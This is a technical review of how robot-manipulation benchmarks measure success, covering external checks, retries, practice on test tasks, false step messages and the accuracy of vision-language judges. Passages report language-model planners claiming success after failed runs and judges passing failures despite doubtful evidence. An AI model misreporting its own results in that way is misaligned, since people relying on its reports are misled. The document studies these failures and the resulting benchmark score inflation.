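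The external-check version succeeded in 77.8% of runs and the self-check version in 74.4%, a difference of 3.4 points (95% interval 0.9 to 6.4). Most of the difference comes from LIBERO-Goal, where the scores are 60.4% and 53.2%. The two versions are almost equal on LIBERO-Spatial, at 81.1% and 80.8%.

Being told that an attempt failed seems to matter little on average, but the results for individual tasks vary widely. The table gives successes out of 50 for eight of the 60 combinations of task and setting. In the "task" setting, the benchmark alters the task, and the table uses the original task's name.

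| Original task | Setting | External check | Self-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | Task | 35 | 2 |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | Position | 34 | 12 |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | Task | 15 | 2 |
| Put the ketchup in the basket | Position | 13 | 0 |
| Turn on the stove | Position | 35 | 35 |
| Put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet | Task | 11 | 11 |
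| Put the butter in the basket | Position | 50 | 50 |
| Put the bowl next to the ramekin on the plate | Position | 31 | 35 |

The external check produced a net gain of 101 successes over the 3,000 runs, an average of 3.4 points, but the first four rows account for 81 of them. Across the other 56 combinations, the net gain is 20 successes in 2,800 runs, or 0.7 points. The overall average is therefore a poor estimate of the gain on almost any one task. The verdict makes no visible difference on most tasks, but there are a few that the robot can do only when it receives one.

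The two versions tie in 23 combinations. In 20 of these, both succeed at least 45 times out of 50, so a retry can add little. The other three are turning on the stove, in both settings, and the altered wine-bottle task with 11 successes. In these three, the robot fails often, and an accurate report of the failure doesn't help, presumably because the robot repeats the same mistake. The self-check version does better in 13 combinations, by at most four runs.

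The large gaps are bigger than independent retries would produce. If the self-check version's 12 successes on the plate push reflect a 24% success rate per attempt, three independent attempts would give about 28 successes, but the robot had 34. For the wine-rack task, a 4% rate would give about 6, but it had 35. Later attempts may have gone better than the first, for example because a second push starts where the first stopped. The self-check version may also have lost successes by mistaking a finished task for a failed one and disturbing it in a retry. Grant and colleagues' counts don't separate these possibilities.

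The ketchup result could have a simpler explanation. SPARK's grasp check passes even if the fingers hold the wrong bottle. The predicate would then show that the ketchup is still not in the basket, giving the robot another chance to pick it up.

### How much comes from retrying at all

The comparison above leaves out a robot that never starts a new attempt, but a smaller set of 600 runs in the same six settings includes one. Even with recovery off, that robot's plans can still include retries of a single step.

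| What can start a new attempt | Successes out of 600 | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 426 | 71.0 |
| Self-checks | 443 | 73.8 |
| External check | 464 | 77.3 |

Retrying with an external check adds 38 successes. The robot gains 17 of these with its own checks, and the other 21 depend on the simulator reporting that an attempt failed. If attempts were independent, three attempts would raise a single-attempt success rate of 71% to 97.6%. The actual rate is 77.3%, which shows that most of SPARK's failures have causes that a new attempt does not remove.

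Being told that an attempt failed matters more when objects move during the task. After a 10 cm slide in LIBERO-Displace, the scripted plan with layered recovery and scene comparison succeeded in 90 of 150 runs using only self-checks, and in 111 when a failed external check could also start a recovery. That gain of 14 percentage points is about four times the average gain on LIBERO-PRO.

This is likely because, without recovery, the scripted plan almost never succeeds after a 10 cm slide, so nearly every success depends on noticing that something has gone wrong. The external check could also trigger recovery in the runs that produced the earlier figure of 30 successes in 45 after a 10 cm slide and the matching results for sudden jumps.

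### More turns for a coding agent

Grant and colleagues took their external-check protocol from RATS, a system described in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026). In RATS, several language-model agents plan a task, write Python code that controls the robot, run it and diagnose any failure. An agent called the goal verifier decides whether the task succeeded, using the simulator's state when a success predicate is available. If the task failed, the diagnosis goes back to the agents that plan and write code, and the robot tries again until it succeeds or uses up its attempts.

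Before the test, RATS practised for 50 rounds on tasks it invented and saved useful code in a library. It scored 43.8% on the six LIBERO-PRO settings, with ten starting states per task. CaP-Agent0, a simpler coding agent that writes a program and revises it after seeing the result, scored 23.2%.

Another experiment separates the effect of RATS's practice from the effect of how it runs at test time. CaP-Agent0 rose to 32.3% when it could use the code library from that practice, while RATS without any practice scored 36.3%. Unpractised RATS led CaP-Agent0 without the library by 13 points, but that lead includes the effects of its planning, its checks on each step and its diagnosis of failures as well as its goal verifier, so it doesn't measure the effect of the verifier's verdict alone.

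Extra turns by themselves helped little. When Zhang and colleagues raised CaP-Agent0's limit from 10 turns to 15, its score went from 23.2% to 26.0%. If each turn had the same independent chance of success, the score would have reached about 33%. This comparison is rough because a turn is not always a complete attempt, but like SPARK's results, it suggests that the same tasks keep failing.

SPARK scores 34 points higher than RATS with the same kind of external check, and still 30.6 points higher with self-checks alone, so the external check can't explain SPARK's lead. The two systems also use different language models, skills and numbers of starting states, so the comparison doesn't show which part of SPARK is responsible.

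### Practice on the tasks in the test

When a system retries, it uses a success or failure signal from the current run. A system can also use signals from earlier runs of the same task to improve its program before the scored runs begin. Most of the highest scores on LIBERO-PRO come from systems that use earlier runs this way.

*Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a language-model planner with a version of π0.5 that receives no further training. The planner moves the arm into position and calls π0.5 for grasps and other contact. For each task, the planner first explores one starting state, and may reset the scene, until it finds a sequence that works. It stores the sequence with object descriptions instead of coordinates and reuses it in the scored runs.

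The system in *Zetta ζ* (Ding, Mi and colleagues, 2026) also leaves its underlying robot model unchanged. Software monitors each run for signs of failure and calls a recovery skill when it finds one. After each batch of practice runs, language-model agents group the failures, look for their causes and propose better monitors and recovery skills. Zetta keeps only the proposals that raise the success rate.

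ASPIRE and RoboAuto each produce one program per task. These details, and the information on what Zetta reads from the simulator, come from Grant and colleagues, who built a competing system.

| System | Preparation | Starting states for practice | Starting states for scoring | Feedback during scored runs | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATS | Practises tasks it invents, with a verdict after each attempt | Its own scenes | 10 per task | Success predicate after each attempt | 43.8 |
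| Harness VLA | Explores each test task until it succeeds | Number 0 | Numbers 1–10 | Success signal after each step | 82.4 |
| RoboAuto | Searches for a program for each test task, with a verdict on every run | 15 per task | Numbers 1–50 | None stated; the program is fixed | 89.1 |
| Zetta | Improves monitors and recovery skills, using true object positions and contacts | Development states of the test tasks | Separate states, by design | Task and grasp predicates | 90.8 |
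| ASPIRE | Writes and repairs a program for each test task | Numbers 51–65 | Numbers 1–50 | None stated; the program is fixed | 98.9 |

The scores can't be strictly ranked because Harness VLA's average includes LIBERO-Long, which the averages for RATS, RoboAuto and ASPIRE leave out. Its 82.4% is also the result with Claude Code as planner, and it scored 72.1% with Codex.

*Harness VLA* is inconsistent about when the planner receives the success signal. In its task definition, the signal arrives only at the end of an episode. But the appendix lists the signal in the file that the planner reads after every step, and the planner's stored advice includes checking the signal before stopping. If the appendix describes the scored runs, the planner is told after each step whether it has finished the task, so it doesn't have to judge for itself when to stop or try again.

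### What practice does to a position test

None of the four systems that practise on the test tasks simply replays its scored runs. ASPIRE, for example, practises on starting states 51 to 65 and is scored on states 1 to 50. This guards against a program that memorises one exact scene, but not against one that suits one layout, because every starting state of a LIBERO-PRO task has the same swapped arrangement with small variations.

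The starting positions Grant and colleagues used for MolmoAct2 were within 3.4 cm of the official ones, and ASPIRE's practice states are probably about as close to its scored states. A swap typically moves an object much farther than that from where it was in the original demonstrations, but a system that practises in the swapped scenes has already seen the new position. So its scored runs test shifts of a few centimetres, which a gripper can partly absorb.

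ASPIRE's 98.9% therefore shows that an agent can write very reliable programs for a layout on which it has practised. Each task cost $10.80 and took 46 minutes of agent time. The result doesn't show whether the programs would work in another layout, though they might if they locate every object with the camera. To find out, researchers would have to let the agent practise in one layout and score its programs in another.

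Harness VLA offers some evidence about what happens with less preparation. On LIBERO-Goal's position changes, it scored 87% with its memory and 31% without it. Without the memory, four of the ten tasks never succeeded, while one succeeded in every run. When the instruction changed instead, removing the memory lowered the score only from 87% to 79%. The planner could work out a new goal on its own, but it needed practice to find a reliable way of handling rearranged objects.

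The same system was also tested on RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-arm tasks, where the planner practised in clean scenes and was scored in randomised ones. It reached 58.4%, 8 points more than the robot model alone (50.4%). On LIBERO-PRO, the gain was 32.4 points, from 50.0% to 82.4%. The tasks and underlying models differ, so the scene change may not fully explain the smaller gain, but practice evidently doesn't always carry over so well.

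Zetta's score rose from 34.5% to 90.8% over its rounds of practice. Ding and colleagues report that some tasks improved suddenly once the system found the right combination of monitor and recovery skill. The success rate for putting a wine bottle in a bowl, for instance, rose from 15% to 95%. Zetta did learn from failure, but according to Grant and colleagues, the signals it receives during a run include the simulator's own checks on whether grasps and tasks succeeded. Its final score therefore depends on that information as well as on the practice.

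Choosing a procedure by its success on the scored runs inflates a score more directly. Harness VLA has a faster mode that replays a stored procedure without calling the planner. For each task, Zhang and colleagues tried several stored procedures and kept the one with the highest success rate on the same starting states they used for the reported result of 72.6%.

Picking the best score from several procedures can inflate the result substantially. If five procedures each have a true success rate of 60% and researchers test each in ten independent runs, the best score will average about 77%. The actual inflation may be smaller, because the number of procedures here is assumed and runs from shared starting states are not fully independent.

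SPARK doesn't practise on the tasks, but its developers, Grant and colleagues, used them when designing it. They consulted the position and task settings while writing its rules for identifying objects. They also used new placements of the same scenes to choose its list of object phrases and a limit on corrections from the wrist camera. Without those two choices, success on the new placements fell from 74.0% to 67.3%. SPARK scored 69.7% with the external check on the wording and object changes, which they did not use when writing the rules.

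An agent can also score highly without practising on the test tasks. OpenRUA, a language-model agent that controls the robot directly, reached 91.8% on the six settings, according to Grant and colleagues. It could take up to 500 turns or 240 minutes per run while the simulator stood still. Skipping practice avoids the problem of familiar layouts, but pausing the simulator introduces another, because a real bowl can move while the agent is choosing its next action.

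### When the score carries over to deployment

A defender of external checks can fairly reply that trying again is a real ability. In the 10 cm displacement test, the scripted plan with no recovery or scene comparison succeeded in 2 of 150 runs under the external-check protocol, compared with 111 when it had both. The external check helped only because the robot could look again and correct its aim.

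Some working robots could also be told reliably whether an attempt succeeded. A scale under a packing box can detect a missing item, and a switch in a machine can confirm that a part is in place. A person can check too, as in the physical trials of Harness VLA, where an operator inspected the scene before recording a success. A test without this feedback would understate what such robots can do.

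A score achieved with external checks is a good guide to how a robot will perform in deployment if the robot gets equally accurate feedback there, at the same point in the task, and can make as many attempts. Its failures also have to be reversible. A robot can try again after leaving a carton beside the basket but not after breaking a glass, so the first-attempt success rate matters more for fragile objects. If the system practised beforehand, the deployment layout also has to resemble the practice layout.

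How much the external-check score overstates the performance of a robot with only self-checks depends on the task. For SPARK's bowl tasks in LIBERO-Spatial, the two scores are 0.3 points apart, so the external-check score would still be a fair estimate. For pushing a plate to the front of the stove after a position change, the success rate is 68% with external checks but 24% with only self-checks.

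## Do success messages after each step take the place of looking?

A step message reaches the planner long before an attempt ends. If it reports that the gripper closed without grasping anything, the planner can try again without examining the scene, but if it wrongly reports success, the planner has to detect the empty gripper itself.

### Where the loop comes from

The loop of acting, reading a message and planning again goes back to *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022). A language model picks a skill, such as "pick up the bowl", and the robot carries it out. Software then adds a line of text about the result to the model's prompt, and the model uses the longer prompt to pick the next skill.

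The language models in that work could not process images, so they relied on text. Huang and colleagues compared success messages with descriptions of the scene. Success messages cover only the last skill, so a message about placing a block omits a tower that the arm knocked over in the process. In one simulated test, scripts wrote both kinds of text, and the researchers added noise to the camera image, the skill's choice of positions and the final placement (a standard deviation of 2 cm). Averaged over eight tasks, the planner succeeded in 38% of runs with only a list of objects. Adding success messages raised this to 43%, and adding a list of the goals reached so far raised it to 51%. The planner with the goal list also wrote out its reasoning, which may explain part of the second increase.

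A physical arm with small placement errors did best with both success messages and text from repeated object recognition. In 20 runs per version, it succeeded 20% of the time when it recognised objects only once, at the start. Success messages alone raised this to 40%, repeated object recognition alone to 45%, and the two together to 90%.

In a third test, people interfered with a mobile robot in an office kitchen so that its skills failed. Without success messages, it completed 12.5% of the manipulation tasks and none of the drawer or mobile tasks. With them, it completed 25% of the manipulation tasks, 44% of the drawer tasks and 25% of the mobile tasks. When a person also told the planner which objects were present, the success rate rose to 75% on the mobile tasks and stayed at 44% on the drawer tasks. The groups are small, but a report of failure seems to be enough when the planner only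 has to repeat the step, and less adequate when it has to choose a different one.

*DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests how much a planner's success depends on accurate text feedback. Its simulated arm stacks blocks, misplaces them by up to 3 cm and has a 10% chance per second of dropping the block it holds. The planner succeeded in 21% of runs without success messages, 34% when a vision-language model generated them from camera images, and 64% when they came from the simulator's true state. Both versions with messages also received scene descriptions, so the gap between them includes the effect of errors in those descriptions. When blocks still dropped but placement was exact, the planner succeeded in 94% of runs with camera-based messages and 99% with messages from the simulator.

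Part of the camera's disadvantage came from when and how the software used it. A version that asked the same vision-language model narrow questions every 0.2 seconds, such as whether the robot was still holding the block, reached 55% in the harder setting.

### AsgardBench

Current planners can process images, so researchers can withhold either the images or the messages and compare the results. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) does this with 108 tasks of 12 types in simulated kitchens, living rooms and bathrooms. One instruction is to drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. The mug may start clean or dirty, full or empty, and there may be other things in the sink, so the same instruction can require different steps.

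The simulator takes care of navigation and grasping. When the model chooses "FIND Mug", for example, the simulator places it in front of the mug. On every turn the model writes a plan for all the remaining steps, but the simulator carries out only the first. The model then receives images from before and after that action, its previous plan and a list of its past actions. The list comes in three versions, shown here for an attempt to wash a mug outside the sink:

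- With no messages, the entry is "CLEAN Mug".
- With brief messages, it is "CLEAN Mug Failure".
- With detailed messages, it adds that the mug must be in the sink.

A run ends when the model has met every goal, tried ten impossible actions in a row, repeated itself more than eight times, or reached a step limit. The limit is 1.5 to 2 times the length of a known solution, with a minimum of 15 to 20 steps.

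The table gives success rates in per cent. Most are medians over several runs of the benchmark, and one task is worth about 0.9 points.

| Model | Images, no messages | Images, brief | Images, detailed | No images, no messages | No images, brief | No images, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 76.5 | – | – | 36.1 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 72.5 | – | – | 35.2 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 71.3 | – | – | 25.0 | – |
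| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.2 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 14.2 | 21.9 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.9 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 38.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 23.1 | 30.6 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 23.4 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 7.2 | 5.8 | 11.1 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 9.5 |

Three models score higher with detailed messages and no images than with images and brief messages: Qwen3-VL (38.3% against 32.4%), Mistral-Large-3 (16.9% against 7.4%) and Llama-4 Maverick (9.5% against 5.8%). Maverick's gap is only four tasks, and both its scores are very low. The other three models with complete results do much worse without images. Kimi-K2.5 falls from 68.8% to 41.4%, GLM-4.6V from 30.6% to 13.9% and GPT-4o from 23.4% to 8.6%.

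Images raise Kimi-K2.5's score by 41 points when there are no messages, 47 with brief messages and 25 with detailed ones, so detailed text replaces roughly half of what the model gains from images. Images raise Qwen3-VL's score by about 19 points with no messages or brief ones, but add nothing with detailed ones. Detailed messages raise GPT-4o's score by 18 points when it has images and by only 4 when it doesn't, so it seems to need both images and detailed messages.

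The three strongest models lose more than half of their score when they have brief messages but no images, so for them a plain record of successes and failures does not take the place of looking. They never received detailed messages, so it is unknown whether those would. All of these models are several generations behind those of late 2026.

### How an error message describes the scene

A detailed message such as "Cannot pick up Egg as it is not visible" gives the model a fact that it would otherwise have to get from the image. A brief message can also provide such a fact, but the model uses up a turn to get it. Under the rules in the prompt, the model can't put food on a dirty plate. A model without images can try to put toast on the plate, receive "Failure" and infer that the plate needs washing. In an example in the prompt, the model tries to drink from a mug, fails and infers that the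 mug is empty.

This works only for conditions that the simulator checks before it allows an action. A plate that has slid 5 cm violates none of these conditions, and the simulator would locate it for the model anyway. AsgardBench therefore shows how planners respond to a dirty mug or a crowded sink, but not how they would respond to an object that moves during a step.

Some earlier benchmarks make it even easier to succeed without looking. LoTa-Bench (2024) tests language models as planners for household tasks, and Tupini and colleagues cite it as a case where explicit messages reduce the need for perception. They make a similar point about the Embodied Agent Interface (2024), which divides planning into modules and analyses the errors in each. Such frameworks often supply a structured description of the scene or detailed error signals, so a model may score well by repairing its plan in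 response to text.

### Why scores fall without messages

When images are available, removing the brief messages lowers Kimi-K2.5's score by 13.6 points, GLM-4.6V's by 7.5 and Qwen3-VL's by 5.5. It makes little difference to the other three models tested.

The drop may reflect fragile plans that the messages had been hiding, but even a careful observer would lose some information without the messages, because some results barely show in the images. A toaster in this simulator, for example, looks almost the same on and off. The prompt also instructs models to treat the record of successes and failures as the truth and to rely on it when an image is ambiguous, so a model that relies on the messages is partly following instructions.

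Images can also show the model that a step succeeded. The simulator draws no hand, so Tupini and colleagues add a translucent one whenever the model is holding something. Removing this overlay lowers GLM-4.6V's score from 30.6% to 15.7%, a larger drop than removing the success messages causes. The other five models tested also do worse without the overlay.

*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) reports that when a language model controlling a simulated robot no longer received summaries of requested and actual motion, its success rate on a set of ten tasks fell slightly, from 90% to 80%, but its average number of planning decisions more than doubled, from 16.7 to 35.6. The model still had camera images and measurements of the robot's state, and could apparently still work out what had happened in most cases. Under AsgardBench's step limit, that many extra decisions could cause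 a task to fail.

Weak tracking of the scene is another likely reason. In *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long pick-and-place tasks, vision-language models broke instructions into steps with up to 93.1% accuracy but tracked the state of the scene with at most 70.8%. A planner with this weakness may have a good plan for the mug but lose track of which steps it has completed.

Removing the success messages takes information away from the planner but doesn't move any objects, so the drop in score doesn't by itself show that a plan is brittle. To test for that, researchers would have to run the same tasks with and without the messages, both with an object moved and with it left in place. If the messages were hiding a brittle plan, removing them should lower the score more when the object has moved than when it hasn't.

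### Can a motor policy use written feedback?

A VLA or world-action model also takes text as input, so one possible fix is to add a correction to its instruction. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried this on LIBERO with the world-action model Fast-WAM. They made the arm drift by adding an offset to every motion command. The offset was either the same in every run or drawn at random for each run. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the commanded and actual motion and wrote corrections such as "push right, slightly".

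| Success rate (%) | Same offset | Random offset | No offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 9 | 42 | 96 |
| Feedback added to the instruction | 0 | 16 | 84 |
| Software subtracts the estimated offset | 84 | 93 | 93 |
| Feedback after training | 87 | 84 | 89 |

Written feedback made the untrained policy worse in all three conditions. The estimates in the feedback were accurate enough to help, because software that subtracted them from the commands restored most of the lost success. Fast-WAM's planned motion changed in the same way when the researchers gave it the opposite correction, so it was reacting to the presence of extra text but not to its meaning.

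To teach the policy to use feedback, Zhang and colleagues ran it with drifting commands and used Claude's estimates to compute the corrected actions. They then trained only the part of the network that produces actions. In about half of the training samples, they replaced the correction with a different one and changed the action to match, so the same scene appeared with different feedback and different correct actions. Without this substitution, the policy could have predicted the action from the scene and ignored the text, much as a VLA can ignore the bowl if the bowl never moves. In a smaller training run, the substitution raised success from 47% to 82% with the same offset and from 56% to 80% with random offsets.

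The feedback in these tests describes a faulty arm, not a displaced object. When the researchers combined random offsets with LIBERO-MAX's mid-run scene changes, the full system raised success only from 4% to 20%.

A learned policy can also fail when a planner sends it a new instruction partway through a task. When the user changed the task after three action chunks, the trained policy completed the new task in 7% of runs, compared with 91% when the arm first retraced its movements. A correct instruction therefore helps little while the arm is in a pose that training never paired with that task. The same weakness appears when an object moves partway through a reach.

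### What happens when the message is false?

No published experiment appears to let an object slip or move, tell the planner that the step succeeded, and measure how often the robot still completes the task. The *DoReMi* test includes dropped blocks and imperfect messages, but it doesn't separate false reports of success from other errors. In *Alpha* (Joy, 2026), a simulated gripper loses a block after grasping it, but the language model plans only once and receives no step messages. Across all the physical faults in that study, the language model and a fixed script succeeded in the same 33 of 60 runs.

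*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct test. A vision-language model sends short commands to a VLA that controls two simulated arms. A detector with access to the simulator's contact data signals when the VLA has finished a command, and control then returns to the vision-language model. The researchers randomly corrupted the detector's answers with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%.

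At a 10% error rate, success did not fall. At higher rates, false reports of completion lowered it drastically, while missed completions lowered it only moderately. Hu and colleagues suggest that a false "command completed" message leads the planner to move on to the next command. The paper plots the success rates but does not list them.

A simple calculation shows how much harm to expect if the planner believes every message. Suppose each attempt at a step works with probability $s$, a failed attempt produces a false success message with probability $e$, and the robot repeats the step until it receives a success message. If real successes always produce one, the chance that the step is really complete when the robot moves on is

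$$P = \frac{s}{s + e(1-s)}$$

If each attempt at a step has a 70% chance of success and the robot retries until it gets a success message, its chance of completing three steps is 88% when 10% of failures are reported as successes, 70% when 30% are, and 56% when 50% are. If every failure is reported as a success, the chance is 34%, the same as with no messages. Hu and colleagues found no loss at 10%, so their planner probably caught some false reports. It also received the current image and, in the study's standard set-up, a description of which objects were touching.

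A false report in this system also interrupts the arm's current motion, which could do harm. But returning control to the planner more often generally improved success in the same study, so the false information is more likely to be the cause of the harm. The study also used static scenes and errors that were independent from one check to the next. A camera that mistakes an empty gripper for a full one will probably make the same mistake a second later, so false reports in real use could be harder to recover from.

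*FEIJOA* (2026) took 20 failed placing and wiping steps from 50 physical trials with Spot, a mobile robot, and replayed each one to the planner. When the planner had only the robot's status text, it marked the failed step as done and moved on in 9 of the 20 cases. It did so in 6 cases when it had images from before and after the step, and in 2 when it also had a separate verifier's verdict.

The difference between 9 and 6 is too small to show that the images helped. When the planner had only the text, it often requested an image and then usually detected the failure, so requesting an image may work better than receiving one unasked. The verifier's result is probably too favourable, because the researchers found the 20 failures by checking cases that the verifier had marked as failed.

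Some false success messages are built into a robot's software. In the navigation tests of *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), the tool that moves the robot reports every requested movement as executed, even if something blocked the way. The model can discover the blockage only by comparing images. A language model analyzed 18 failed runs and identified this problem as one of two main causes, but no human checked its diagnosis.

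Work outside manipulation also suggests that models attend more to reported errors than to contradictions they have to find themselves. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested language models that use software tools and found that they detected faults 32 points less often when there was no error message. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) gave simulated agents a false description of their own colour and let them consult a mirror. The agents usually looked, but did not reliably act on what they saw.

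A planner can also be wrong about the whole task when every step message is accurate, for example when the robot has picked up the wrong object. *RUIBench* (2026), a study of how language models use robot controls, tested whether reports of failed actions would stop models from claiming success at the end of a failed run. With the reports, the share of failed runs that ended in such a claim fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75.0%, but the robot did not complete more tasks.

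## How well can a robot tell that it has succeeded?

Without an external check, a robot has to judge each attempt with its own sensors. The check can be as simple as measuring the gap between the gripper's fingers or as elaborate as using a large model to evaluate a video of the attempt. All of these checks sometimes pass a failed attempt. If that happens often enough, a robot that has become much worse at finding objects will report only slightly fewer successes.

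### What each self-check measures

The simplest self-check is to measure the gap between the gripper's fingers. This gives only the object's width, so SPARK, the planner built by Grant and colleagues, can't use it to detect that the gripper holds the wrong bottle. A force sensor can also measure weight or detect contact, but its readings for two full bottles of the same size are much the same.

After a release, the robot can also use its camera to find the object again. SPARK's placement check fails if the gripper held nothing or didn't open. Otherwise the software looks for the object and tests whether it lies over the target. The check also passes if the software can't find the object, so a bottle that has rolled out of view counts as placed. The check can also repeat the mistake that caused the failure. If the vision software mistook barbecue sauce for ketchup before the grasp, it may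 do so again when it examines the basket.

Self-checks can also end a task too early. In a simulated wiping task, SPARK scrubs until the dirty patch on the camera image stops shrinking. It failed in 43 of 100 runs, and in 24 of those it stopped because the patch was no longer shrinking, though marks were still on the table.

A vision-language model can judge the whole attempt from the instruction and a set of images or a video, without a separate rule for each task. But the visual evidence can be tiny. For example, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully in its hole.

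Failure detectors instead monitor the policy while it acts. At each step, the detector in *SAFE* (2025) uses a small network to compute a failure score from the activations in a VLA's last layer. It raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *SAFE* compares this method with two other signals. One is the model's uncertainty about each action token, on the theory that failure is more likely when uncertainty is high. The other is how much successive action chunks disagree where they overlap in time, since a large disagreement suggests that the policy is failing.

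A policy can act consistently and still be wrong. When π0.5 moves towards the wrong object in a familiar way, a consistency check would probably detect little. The corrector built by Pan and colleagues compares expected and actual changes in the image, so it would probably also miss an arm that steadily carries the wrong bottle.

### Why a large drop in success can look small

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the robot reports success after a failure with probability $f$. If it also recognises every real success, it reports success at the rate

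$$R = p + (1-p)f$$

With $f = 0.5$, a robot reports half of its failures as successes, so if it succeeds in 50% of attempts, it reports success in 75%. If moving the objects cuts its true success rate to 10%, it still reports success in 55%, so the reported rate falls by only 20 points when the true rate falls by 40.

Retries hide even more of the drop. Suppose the robot can make up to three independent attempts and stops after the first one it classifies as a success.

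| | Objects in their usual places (%) | Objects moved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True success, one attempt | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| Reported success, one attempt | 75.0 | 55.0 |
| Reported successes that are false | 33.3 | 81.8 |
| True success, up to three attempts | 65.6 | 16.5 |
| Reported success, up to three attempts | 98.4 | 90.9 |

With three attempts, true success falls by 49 points and reported success by less than 8. Each retry gives the robot another chance to succeed, but also another chance to mistake a failure for a success and stop.

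The third row gives how often the robot is wrong when it reports success. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) gives figures for two simulated tasks, with 500 episodes per task that the robot had flagged as successes. In the transfer task, with random shifts of about 1.5 cm, 47.6% of these reports were false. In the insertion task, with shifts of about 0.5 cm, 31.8% were false. Object rotation and friction also varied, so the shifts alone may not explain the false reports. These percentages are shares of the reported successes, not of the failures, so they aren't values of $f$.

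The formula rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the robot never misses a success. If it overlooks real successes with probability $m$, the reported rate becomes

$$R = p(1-m) + (1-p)f = f + (1-m-f)\,p$$

so a true change in $p$ appears $1-m-f$ times as large. This factor follows directly from balanced accuracy, one of the measures that researchers use for judges. Balanced accuracy $B$ is the average of two shares: the successes that the judge labels correctly and the failures that it labels correctly. That makes $B = 1-(m+f)/2$ and the factor $2B-1$. A judge with 75% balanced accuracy shows half of any real drop, and one that guesses at random shows none of it.

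Missed successes also cause needless retries. In the three-attempt example with $p = 0.5$, setting $m = 0.1$ lowers true success from 65.6% to 63.0%, if each retry starts the task from scratch. The drop would be larger if a retry could damage the finished work, for instance by knocking over a bottle that was already in the right place.

The other assumption is that $f$ stays the same when objects move. If it does, anyone who knows $f$ and $m$ can calculate the true success rate as $(R-f)/(1-m-f)$. But $f$ could rise from 50% to about 72% as the true success rate falls from 50% to 10%. If the robot also misses no successes, it reports 75% success both before and after the objects move. Correcting the second report with the old $f$ would then give a true success rate of 50% instead of 10%.

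### How often judges are wrong

*FailBench*, by Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), is the broadest test of vision-language judges. They gave 13 models 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, 12 of which used physical robots. The best model by average score, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 77%. None of the 13 is among the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, so current judges may do better.

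Results on a single kind of robot can look much stronger. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained an open model on 52,598 episode records and measured 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new episodes from one robot model. The accuracy of *Guardian*, a vision-language judge trained to recognise robot failures, differed greatly between datasets. *Guardian* (2025) reports that it recognised 91% of successful executions and 76% of failed ones, so $m$ was 9% and $f$ was 24%. In *FailBench*, its average balanced accuracy was only 63%.

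The last column applies the factor $2B-1$ to a true drop of 40 points, assuming that the judge's error rates don't change.

| Judge | Recordings | Balanced accuracy (%) | Reported drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | One robot model | 95 | 36 |
| Guardian | Four test sets in *Guardian* | 84 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Simulated LIBERO-90 and Meta-World tasks | 82 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Average of 13 sources | 77 | 22 |
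| Guardian | Average of 13 sources | 63 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Assembly with tight contact | 60 | 8 |

The fourteenth source contains only failures, so we can't calculate balanced accuracy for it, but we can measure $f$ directly. Gemini 3 Flash identified 40% of its 30 failures in one run and 57% in another, which puts $f$ at 60% and 43%. Gemma 4, an open model with nearly the same average score, identified 73% and 63%. Thirty episodes are too few for precise estimates, but the $f$ of 50% in the worked example is within the range of real judges.

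Judges also tend to report success when the evidence is unclear. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma 4's written reasoning and found that it often mentioned a doubtful detail, yet the model still passed the attempt. In one recording, an apple fell and never reached the bowl, but the model's reasoning described it as visible there. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help, since the model's wrong answers came with an average of 1,868 characters of reasoning and its right ones with 1,464.

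Cropping the image to the area that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average by 2.3 points, though the result on the simulated LIBERO-90 and Meta-World recordings fell by 2.

Special training for failure detection did not help on unfamiliar recordings. All five specialised judges scored below the general models that their developers started from, although two of the gaps were negligible. RoboFAC-7B, for example, labelled all 30 failures in one set correctly, but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so a judge that labelled every attempt a failure would have scored almost as well.

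### Alarms from inside the policy

*SAFE* measures its detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. The better version of SAFE's own detector averaged 81% on simulated tasks it had trained on and 78% on new ones. On new tasks, the best token-uncertainty measure reached 62% and the best consistency check between action chunks reached 74%.

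These averages don't indicate where to set the alarm threshold. SAFE sets it so that at most a chosen share of successful runs triggers an alarm. This limits $m$ but not $f$, because the calculation uses no failed runs. In work on failure detectors, a "false positive" is a false alarm, which is the opposite error from a false report of success.

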